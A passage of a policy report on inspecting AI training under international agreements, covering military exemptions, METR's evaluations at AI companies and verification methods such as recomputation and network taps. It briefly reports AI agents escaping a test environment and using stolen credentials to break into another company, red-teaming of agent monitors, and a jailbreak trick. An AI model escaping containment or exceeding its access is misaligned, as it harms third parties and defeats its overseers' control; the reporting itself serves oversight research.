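Article 3 of the convention has separate rules for national security and national defence. Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that it still respects international law, including human rights law, and its own democratic institutions. The state can choose whether to use this exemption, whereas Article 3(4) excludes national defence automatically and without conditions. The European Commission (2025) links the defence exclusion to the Council of Europe's statute,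 which keeps defence out of the organisation's work. An intelligence agency's surveillance system would usually fall under Article 3(2) and an army's targeting system under Article 3(4).

While governments were still negotiating the convention, ECNL (2023), a European group that works on civil society law, argued against a blanket exemption. It pointed out that older human rights treaties let states restrict rights for national security only if the restriction is provided for by law, necessary and proportionate. The final wording attaches conditions to the exemption, though Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) still calls it a blanket one. Other states would find the conditions hard to enforce because the convention relies on national oversight bodies and a conference of its members.

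Article 3(3) contains a less prominent exemption that would matter more for inspecting training runs. It leaves out research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A new model is trained before anyone can use it, so an AI agreement with the same clause would not cover training runs, even those at a purely commercial company, although training is the activity that most proposals would limit.

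The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies in 27 countries and also binds American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a company runs them (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). *Recital 24* explains that defence and national security are the member states' responsibility and that public international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

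The word "exclusively" limits this exemption considerably. If a company sells the same system to hospitals and a navy, it must follow the Act, but a version made only for the navy is exempt. An AI treaty with the same wording would therefore cover most leading models. The American exclusion in nuclear safeguards is much broader because it also applies to civilian sites associated with security work.

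Even the EU AI Act's national security exemption is difficult to apply. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points to the unclear boundary between national security, which is exempt, and public security, which is not. A company could also develop a system for the army and find civilian customers later. The Act would apply once civilian use began, too late for an inspector to observe the training run.

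### The civilian limit at the United Nations

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Each government co-sponsored the other's resolution, and both resolutions covered only non-military AI. In August 2025 the Assembly adopted without a vote the terms for two new bodies, a 40-member scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which are also limited to non-military AI. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, describes a clear separation at the UN between military and civilian AI.

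Excluding military AI has not been enough to keep American support. The United States stayed away from the Dialogue's launch in September 2025. The day before, it had told the Security Council that global governance would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that in late November 2026 a UN committee approved another resolution on non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, despite American and European objections. Russia had proposed the resolution, and Kommersant reports that the full Assembly will consider it in December. A military exemption can address concerns about military secrecy, but Washington's objections were closer to concerns about sovereignty.

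### Rules for military AI without inspectors

The State Department published the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in November 2023, and more than 50 governments have endorsed it. Those governments promise legal reviews of military AI, supervision of its riskiest uses by senior officials, and ways to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Each government judges its own compliance. China has not endorsed the declaration.

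The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started, produce non-binding statements. The United States and China both endorsed the first statement, at The Hague in 2023. China declined to endorse the second, in Seoul in 2024, and both countries declined to sign the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries at that summit signed, according to BTW Media.

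Countries have held talks in Geneva for more than a decade on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks take place under a convention on conventional weapons whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Two months later, seven countries proposed starting negotiations on binding rules.

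That attempt failed on 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how negotiators weakened the text overnight. They replaced the proposed "protocol" with an "instrument", and by 3:30 a.m. they had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" because Russia would not accept the stronger word. The parties now have until 2028 to elaborate a possible accord, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and it may not be binding.

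Accounts of the American role differ. Løvold, whose organisation campaigns for a treaty, blames the United States as well as Russia. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that diplomats told the Guardian that Russia stalled while American delegates looked for a compromise. It also lists China among the states willing to have a new protocol. This may commit China to little, because the definition it proposed in 2018 covers only weapons that few armies would want. Among other things, the weapons must be impossible to stop once they have started and must learn in ways their users did not expect.

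| Instrument | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Signed, not ratified | Took no part in negotiations |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Led it | Did not endorse |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed | Declined |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | Declined | Declined |
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2025 | Against | Neither against nor abstaining |
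| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Against | Abstained |
| Proposal for binding rules on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Reluctant | Willing, by one account |

The United States voted for the 2024 versions of both UN resolutions, before the change of administration. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's explanation that the 2025 text on military AI might lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". The main concrete step in that text was three days of informal talks. The United States also voted against a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, which passed in committee by 115 votes to 8.

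China's record looks more cooperative, but none of these texts would have let a foreigner into a Chinese military site. The votes are better evidence of how each government views international rules than of how it views inspection.

### Does a treaty need the exemption?

Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* explains that governments want responsible limits on military AI, but not limits that a less conscientious enemy could exploit. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, called this a "prisoner's dilemma" at A Coruña.

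Supporters of an exemption can also argue that no government will show a rival how it would fight, so a treaty requiring this would lose the members it most needed. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* makes a similar argument, calling the European convention's exclusions necessary to satisfy many nations. The United States signed that convention, which gives the argument some support, though it might also have signed one with narrower exclusions. An exemption would still leave much to inspect, since private companies own most of the largest AI data centres.

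Governments have sometimes agreed to inspections of their military sites and weapons, so military exemptions are not a general rule. Under New START, American and Russian officers counted warheads on each other's missiles, and the Chemical Weapons Convention opens military sites to inspectors. Both treaties were about weapons, so a military exemption would have left little to inspect. Governments accepted the inspections because the inspectors' questions were narrow and other members faced the same inspections.

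Brekelmans's dilemma can also be an argument for inspection. A government that signs a REAIM statement cannot tell whether its rivals are keeping to it. If it could check, it would have less reason to fear that its own restraint would leave it vulnerable. A state might therefore accept a commitment it would otherwise refuse if compliance could be verified, provided the checks did not reveal too much.

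The main argument against an exemption is that it may cover the most dangerous work. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have reasons to build AI that attacks computer networks or chooses targets. They work in secret, so fewer outsiders would notice a serious fault, and fear of falling behind an enemy could lead them to take risks that a company would avoid. An agreement on commercial AI alone might make this worse, because a government that wanted to continue a banned project could move it to a military site, and each side would suspect the other of doing so even if neither was.

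### The same models and data centres for both customers

An exemption would do less harm if military AI used models and computers separate from civilian ones. But in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to adapt their AI for national security, and all four companies also sell to civilian customers.

Anthropic then asked for assurances that the armed forces would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. But CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out a strategy for the Pentagon to adopt AI faster. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

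The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, writing in November 2026, describes two conflicting court rulings. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

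The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about who decides how the armed forces use AI. If the Pentagon distrusts an American supplier's influence over a model, it is unlikely to welcome a Chinese inspector who wants to read the model's training code. An inspector who only counted chips, however, would have no say in how the armed forces use AI. The dispute is stronger evidence of how much military and commercial AI work overlap. If military use were enough to exempt a model, the US government could withhold from inspection the commercial data centres that trained Claude.

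China's policy of military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in 2015, calls for companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology, staff and facilities. This gives American officials a reason to distrust any Chinese data centre labelled civilian, though it does not prove that every Chinese AI company works for the army. It would also give Beijing a reason to refuse inspection of any data centre it wanted to keep closed. Chinese officials could say much the same about American companies with Pentagon contracts.

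Militaries can also adapt civilian models without the developers' help. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Llama, whose weights the American company Meta had published, for military intelligence work. The European Union excluded military AI from its AI Act but has since begun to combine civilian and military AI in its policy as well. Bruun and colleagues note that its October 2025 strategy for spreading the use of AI includes defence among 11 priority sectors.

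Military and civilian AI are easier to separate when models are run than when they are trained. An army can run its copy of a model on a closed military network, but the model may have been trained in an ordinary commercial data centre. An agreement could therefore require inspections of all large training runs but exempt armed forces' use of finished models. This would protect most operational secrets. It would work less well if running models became dangerous in itself, which MIRI's drafters expect once models can automate much of AI research.

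### What 100,000 exempt chips could do

Suppose a government withholds one military data centre with 100,000 AI chips. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about as many as an H100, but spends part of its time waiting for data and achieves 40% of that. Together the chips perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

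Even Belfield's proposed agency, the more lenient of the two plans described earlier, would give a run of that size special scrutiny.

A rich government could build a cluster of this size. In 2024, the company xAI assembled 100,000 H100s in Memphis in about four months. A government might not need to build one if the exemption depended on what a data centre was doing at the time. It could rent a commercial data centre, call the work there military for a month and then return it.

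With more time, the government would need far fewer chips. At the same speed, about 7,900 chips could complete the run in a year. Better training methods would reduce the number further. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, as estimated in MIRI's draft, about 2,600 chips could produce an equally capable model a year later. The exemption would have to be very small to prevent such a run.

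### Four ways to write the exemption

An AI agreement could exclude all military computing, let the host country declare which sites it will withhold from inspection, admit inspectors under managed access, or exempt a limited number of chips. The run in the table is the 10²⁶ FLOP run from the example.

| Design | What the rival learns | What happens to a secret run at a military site |
|---|---|---|
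| Full exclusion | Nothing beyond its own intelligence | The run is legal |
| Exclusion by the host's declaration | Which sites the host withholds | The run is legal at a listed site |
| Managed access | How many chips a site has and how they are connected | Inspectors can tell whether the site could carry out the run |
| Exclusion under a cap | The largest number of chips that can be exempt | The run takes too long, if the count is right |

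An agreement that fully excluded military and intelligence AI would be the easiest to sign, but the exclusion would also make satellites and spies less useful for detecting violations. A data centre with 100,000 chips might draw around 140 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment, so it would be hard to hide. But if the United States found one in China, China could say it was military and therefore exempt, and the United States would not know whether China was cheating.

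A declaration would improve on this, because any large site missing from both the inspected list and the withheld list would be a violation. Other countries could also learn from what a government withheld. A government that withheld two intelligence centres might be protecting real secrets, while one that withheld all its largest clusters would be expecting only other countries to follow the rules. The declaration would reveal little that a rival's satellites had not already seen. But the host could still carry out the 29-day run at a withheld site, so a declaration would suit an agreement on commercial AI better than an agreement that limits the most capable models.

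Managed access would deal with that run if the inspectors' task were narrow enough. They could count chips and look at the cables between them with the screens off and the code out of reach. Large training runs need very fast connections among thousands of chips. A site with only slow links between small groups of chips could run a model that answers soldiers' questions, but would struggle to train a leading one. The agreement could require military sites to be wired that way. If a site had fast connections throughout, the inspectors would know that it could train such a model but not whether it had. The host would also have to reveal how much computing power its forces had at each site.

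An agreement could let each government use a fixed number of chips for any purpose and require it to open the rest to inspection, which would avoid most arguments about what counts as military. To keep a 10²⁶ FLOP training run from finishing within a year, the cap would have to be below about 7,900 chips. Military planners in both countries would probably ask for many more. With 50,000 chips, the run would take 58 days. The cap would also need to fall as training methods improved, and an army that had built its systems around the original number would resist giving up chips.

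The cap works only if inspectors know how many chips a country has. Suppose the United States estimates that China has two million and inspects all but the permitted few thousand. If the estimate is 5% too low, another 100,000 chips would go uncounted, enough for the whole 29-day run. Smuggled chips could easily cause an error of that size. The cap also would not prevent smaller changes to existing models. The MIRI draft limits further training of the largest existing models to 10²³ FLOP, which 7,900 exempt chips could complete in about nine hours.

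An agreement to limit the most capable models would probably need to combine these designs. Governments would declare their military sites and accept a cap, and inspectors would count the chips there under managed access without asking what the chips were computing. Each side would still learn fairly accurately how much military computing power the other had. China has refused to disclose this kind of information about its nuclear forces.

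## Outside evaluators in AI companies and the protection of trade secrets

If an AI agreement exempted some military computing, most inspections would take place at private companies, which worry about trade secrets. Several American AI companies have already let in evaluators, independent specialists who test models and check safety measures. Their visits are evidence of how much concern about trade secrets limits access for outsiders who represent neither a competitor nor a rival government.

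### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit based in Berkeley, California. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts of a report on its models, with and without redactions. For a report on another model in February 2026, the company also answered more than two dozen questions, and METR assessed whether the redactions were justified. In a more hands-on exercise in March, listed in METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

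The most thorough visit began in August 2026. Evaluators from METR spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, working about as many hours as two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal figures on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic also provided company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

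METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the development of new AI. It concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. Readers had to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material included an analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR had kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

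Anthropic was probably not trying to hide bad news, since it let METR publish a conclusion that alarmed many readers. Anyone judging how fast AI research is going has to learn what the researchers do and what holds them back, and a competitor would like to know the same things.

### How the public and private versions differed

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, and METR read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. The public report said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.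 The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but the public wording suggested more confidence than Anthropic had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, found a similar gap. They reviewed the internal report for METR without the deeper access described above. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing. They too thought the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But examples left out of the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

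A rival government that saw only the public versions would therefore have had a more reassuring picture than METR did on both subjects. It would have good reason to demand the private versions, which Anthropic could reasonably refuse to hand over.

Even a friendly evaluator makes concessions to get access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies let METR examine their most capable internal models. METR allowed them to withdraw silently and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its assessment, and it tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies. Chinese inspectors at an American company would hardly be as tactful, and the company would expect this when deciding whether to admit them.

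Secrets can also leak from evaluators. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key for using public models, and that in May attackers probed its systems, trying to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive but considers both incidents near-misses. An international inspectorate that held secrets from every leading AI company would attract more capable attackers.

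### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, which published a detailed report in late August.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) described reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI-safety organisation. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports the researchers' account and OpenAI's, which the company gave a week later. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies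 on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say which information or which policies.

Korbak said OpenAI had told him it fired him because of the way he communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter, the three dismissed employees wrote that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also warned that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

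The published evidence does not show who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can invite an evaluator and still punish an employee for telling the evaluator more than managers had approved. OpenAI had given outside evaluators some access. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring systems by a METR employee and a colleague from another research group.

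The dispute is a warning for any AI agreement that relies on interviews. If engineers think they could lose their jobs for talking to an evaluator their employer invited, they will tell a Chinese inspector very little. The agreement would have to specify which questions they may answer and protect them when they do, much as it would have to protect the engineer in Hangzhou from prosecution.

### What American companies and lawmakers have accepted

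Anthropic reports in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic adds that evaluators should own no shares in the company they examine. Under these arrangements, the companies still decide whom to invite.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires some disclosure from AI developers. Its strictest rules apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their safety policies, report serious incidents to the state and send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.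 The law does not require an outside audit. The governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required one.

SB 53 also protects safety staff who tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company about a serious danger. That list does not include foreign inspectors or private evaluators such as METR.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would go much further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the draft has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. When President Johnson offered private nuclear reactors for inspection, a federal agency already had authority over them, and the act would help give the government comparable authority over AI companies. Companies used to having American officials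 on site might also adapt more easily to international inspectors, as chemical companies did. But the evaluators would answer to the American government, and their presence would not oblige it to share what they learned.

### Chinese reviews and published weights

Chinese companies face a compulsory review by their own government. Under rules from 2023, a company must usually pass a security assessment and file its service with the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, before offering the public a service such as a chatbot. By March 2025, 346 services had completed the process. Officials can require a company to explain where its training data came from, how much it used and how its algorithms work, but the rules require them to keep any trade secrets they learn confidential.

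A technical standard for the Chinese government's reviews of public AI models calls for at least 2,000 test questions and lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". In 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials had carried out one such review in a conference room at a developer's office. Chinese developers are therefore used to showing officials material that an American company would show only to an evaluator it had chosen. But the rules do not cover models that are not offered to the public in China, so a secret training run would fall outside them. Foreign governments have no part in these reviews.

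Many Chinese companies publish their model weights, which American companies usually keep secret. This has allowed the American government to test Chinese models without asking permission. In September 2025 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

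Published weights say much less about how a developer trained the model. DeepSeek published more than most in its report on DeepSeek-V3, including that the model used 37 billion of its parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) for each token, or fragment of text, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

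DeepSeek also reported 2.788 million chip-hours. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the chips could have performed about 10²⁵ operations in that time, so they would have run at about a third of full speed, which is plausible. But both figures come from DeepSeek. Someone with only the weights could count the parameters but could not confirm the number of tokens, and if the true number were twice as high, the training run would be twice as large. DeepSeek's chip-hours also leave out its earlier experiments. An inspector would still have to visit the data centre, even though DeepSeek had already released the finished model.

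### Which secrets an inspection would touch

An AI company's main secrets are its model weights, training methods, data, customer information and cluster layout (how many chips it has and how it connects them). How many of these an inspector needs to see depends on what the inspector is trying to verify.

| Secret | To count chips | To measure a training run | To test a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Not needed | Needed for re-running part of the work | Inspectors use the model but need no copy |
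| Training methods | Not needed | Code needed for a re-run | Rarely needed |
| Training data | Not needed | The amount, and a portion for a re-run | Rarely needed |
| Customer information | Not needed | How much computing customers use, but not what for | Not needed |
| Cluster layout | Needed | Needed | Not needed |

Re-running is the most revealing check in the table. The inspector picks a stretch of a declared training run, starts from the weights the company saved at that point, repeats the training with the same code and data, and compares the result with the next saved weights. A match is good evidence that the record is genuine, but the check brings together the weights, code and data, which are three of the most valuable secrets. Researchers are working on ways to re-run training without showing these secrets to the inspector.

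Customer information is easier to protect because an inspector does not need to read, for example, a hospital's conversations with a chatbot. Inspectors cannot ignore customer work altogether, though, because a company could record a secret training run as work for a customer.

A company cannot withhold its cluster layout from an inspector who has come to count chips. Companies often announce the size of a new data centre, so the total may not be very sensitive. How they connect the chips and divide them between projects is more valuable. Anthropic cites compute information as an example of what it considers commercially sensitive. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. Even the lightest inspection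 of a data centre would therefore bring inspectors close to information that companies protect, though it would reveal far less than METR saw at Anthropic.

MIRI's draft treaty would reveal more than METR's visit in one respect, because American and Chinese inspectors would read all the code and data for medium-sized training runs. Inspectors would need much of this access to enforce the draft's ban on unapproved techniques. An agreement that limited only the size of training runs could let companies withhold most of their code.

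### Why METR's access would not extend to Chinese inspectors

METR does not sell AI models, so it has no commercial use for Anthropic's training methods. It also operates in the United States, where Anthropic could sue it for breaking a confidentiality agreement. A Chinese inspector could go home with the same knowledge and pass it to a Chinese laboratory, and an American court could do little about it. Treaties also commonly give inspectors legal immunity.

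Redactions in METR's report keep Anthropic's trade secrets from readers, but METR itself still sees them. Redactions would not solve the problem with a Chinese inspector, because the inspector is the person the company most wants to keep the information from. MIRI's draft would make this even harder to manage, because both governments would receive everything relevant to compliance unfiltered.

The American government would have its own objections, even if the company had none. Its export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. It has been more relaxed about allies. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release since 2024. These tests give a foreign state real access, but Britain is a close intelligence partner and the tests are voluntary.

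METR's experience weakens the claim that nobody can inspect an AI company without ruining its business. Anthropic let outsiders study some of its most sensitive figures for weeks and continued to compete. The visit also suggests that a small team with good access can reach a useful judgment. American companies could plausibly accept inspectors who counted chips and checked a few totals, if the inspectors could not take the details away. They would have much stronger grounds for refusing a Chinese team that wanted to stay for eleven weeks and interview their researchers.

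## Inspection methods designed to reveal less

American AI companies might admit inspectors who could not take details away, and several research groups are designing inspections of that kind. Under New START, inspectors counted warheads that were kept under covers and learned little about the warheads themselves. An equivalent AI inspection would check one fact, such as whether a training run stayed below a limit, without showing anyone the code, the data or the weights. That would meet both secrecy objections, but not the one about sovereignty.

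Baker and colleagues divide inspection into four questions: whether the company did the computing it declared, whether that computing followed the rules, whether the declared data centres did anything else, and whether there are undeclared data centres. The whole system is only as strong as the inspectors' weakest answer, because a state that wants to cheat will exploit it.

### Six layers of verification

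Baker and colleagues group the available methods into six layers, and think that each layer, fully developed, could answer all four questions.

| Layer | What it checks | What it could expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Code, data and weights, if someone breaks the chip's security | Basic versions exist, but probably would not withstand a state |
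| Taps on the links between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Samples of the data that chips exchange | A pilot in 2026; the strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| Sensors for power, heat and similar signals | Whether the chips did more work than declared | How busy the chips are, and with what kind of work | Early laboratory tests |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that an employee knows about | Whatever the employee decides to tell | Usable soon |
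| Interviews | Any violation that an employee knows about | Whatever the employee lets slip | Usable soon |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies and sensors can reach | Whatever spies and sensors can reach | In use already |

Security features in the chips would give inspectors the most complete information. One feature, secure boot, stops a chip from starting with unapproved system software. The approved software could then make the chip sign a record of which code and data produced which model. Another, Confidential Computing, lets two parties feed encrypted material into a program that both have already read. The chip signs the result without revealing either party's material to the other. Britain's AI Security Institute has used Confidential Computing to run safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

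Chips have a poor security record, however. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's versions of these features. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security chip that had a high security certification. Manufacturers usually cannot repair such flaws in chips already sold, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Even if the chips were secure, Chinese regulators would be unlikely to accept an American chip's signed report on a Chinese data centre, because they have already suspected a back door in the H20.

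The three layers that depend on people work better on larger projects. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model and Google named 1,254 to Gemini, and any of them could talk. But a government could limit a secret project to a small, closely watched group, which could shrink further as AI takes over more of the research. These layers also protect the technical ones, since anyone who tampers with a chip design needs accomplices at the factory, who could also talk. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping interviews to one subject by agreeing on a narrow list of questions, which would help only if the interviewee kept to it.

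### Recomputing a sample of declared work

Recomputation tests whether a training run happened as the developer described it. Inspectors repeat part of the run and check whether they get the same result. They need the developer's weights, code and data to do this, so those secrets are safe only if the facility where inspectors repeat the run is secure.

During the run, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each saved copy, which is a short number calculated from the file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from this number, so the developer reveals nothing about the weights at this stage. Any change to the file would change the number, which prevents the developer from rewriting the record later. After the run, the inspectors choose some intervals at random. The developer loads the material for those intervals into a small "trusted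 cluster", which repeats that part of the run and compares the result with the next saved copy.

Each side secures the cluster against the other. The inspecting side supplies and operates the computers so that it can trust the answer they produce. The host controls the room, supervises the operators, watches their screens, searches them as they leave, and blocks radio signals, with a metal cage if necessary. Ideally, the only information that leaves the room is a yes or no. An AI system could also do the checking and have its memory wiped afterwards, which is impossible with a human inspector, but both governments would first have to trust it.

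If a developer divides a run of 10²⁶ FLOP into 10,000 intervals and fakes 5% of them, inspectors who repeat 60 random intervals have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of hitting at least one fake. Those intervals contain 6 × 10²³ operations, which 1,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed could repeat in about 17 days. Shorter intervals would make the check faster, but the developer would have to store more copies of the weights.

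A careful cheater would fake much less than 5%. It could join the records of two different runs and present them as one, so that only the join was false. The same 60 checks would find that join 0.6% of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore want inspectors to run tests that need little computing on every interval, and to repeat a few intervals in full. A developer could also submit code that looks like training but copies in weights computed beforehand. Inspectors can make this harder by requiring the developer to process its data in a random order, and by checking each saved model for traces of the data it was last trained on. Random ordering does not work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as some models do in training by trial and error. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments, and someone may find a method that defeats all of them.

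The trusted cluster also needs suitable chips. A Chinese company that trained its model on Huawei chips might have to rewrite its code for American ones. Otherwise, American inspectors would have to trust a cluster of Huawei chips. Scher and Thiergart call computing equipment that both sides trust "a tall order".

Inspectors can check finished models in a similar way, by rerunning a sample of a model's answers to confirm that the chips were running a permitted model. This would suit an agreement that paused all training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, considers checks on training more technically demanding but warns against relying mostly on checks on finished models. Checks on training would allow some training to continue, which both governments would probably insist on.

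### Monitoring the links between chips

Recomputation cannot find a training run that the developer left out of its records. Network monitoring is meant to address this by checking whether a declared data centre did only its declared work.

A large training run uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A network tap is a device that copies some of this traffic. It would record randomly chosen links at random moments, so the host would never know when it could run undeclared work without being recorded. A secure computer at the site would compare the sample with the traffic that the declared work should have produced. Because the tap makes its own record, a government agency could not delete entries from it, whereas it could delete entries from a data centre's logs before handing them over.

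The tap has access to very sensitive data, possibly including parts of the model and of customers' requests. Secrecy therefore depends on keeping that data inside the secure computer and releasing only a short result. The host could keep the equipment off the internet and limit how much information leaves it.

Coverage is the main technical weakness. Some links between chips run through proprietary parts that manufacturers would have to redesign before anyone could tap them. Taps placed farther away, for instance between racks, capture less of the traffic. Inspectors can learn little from encrypted traffic unless the host shares the key. A precise system might also need a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

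Scher and Thiergart describe a cruder method that restricts the links between chips instead of monitoring them, like the slow wiring that an agreement could require at military sites. A data centre could connect its chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links only inside each group. This would work well for a data centre that only serves customers, but would be useless where the agreement allows large training runs.

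Cryptography might eventually make taps less important. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by the researcher Naci Cankaya, describes a monitoring system that rival states could add to existing data centres. Cankaya has since called this version outdated because he underestimated how soon zero-knowledge proofs could be practical. These proofs convince an outsider that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer that could produce such a proof on its own computers would not have to bring its weights into a room with foreign inspectors. He also sees promise in less invasive ways of collecting evidence than taps.

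The idea has supporters in both countries. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that privacy-preserving computation would let the United States and China verify a treaty without giving up secrets. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on Tsinghua University's website, Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened while revealing nothing about a model's weights or data. Neither writer speaks for a government, but it helps that a Chinese specialist is making an argument that American engineers also make.

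### What the 2026 tests found

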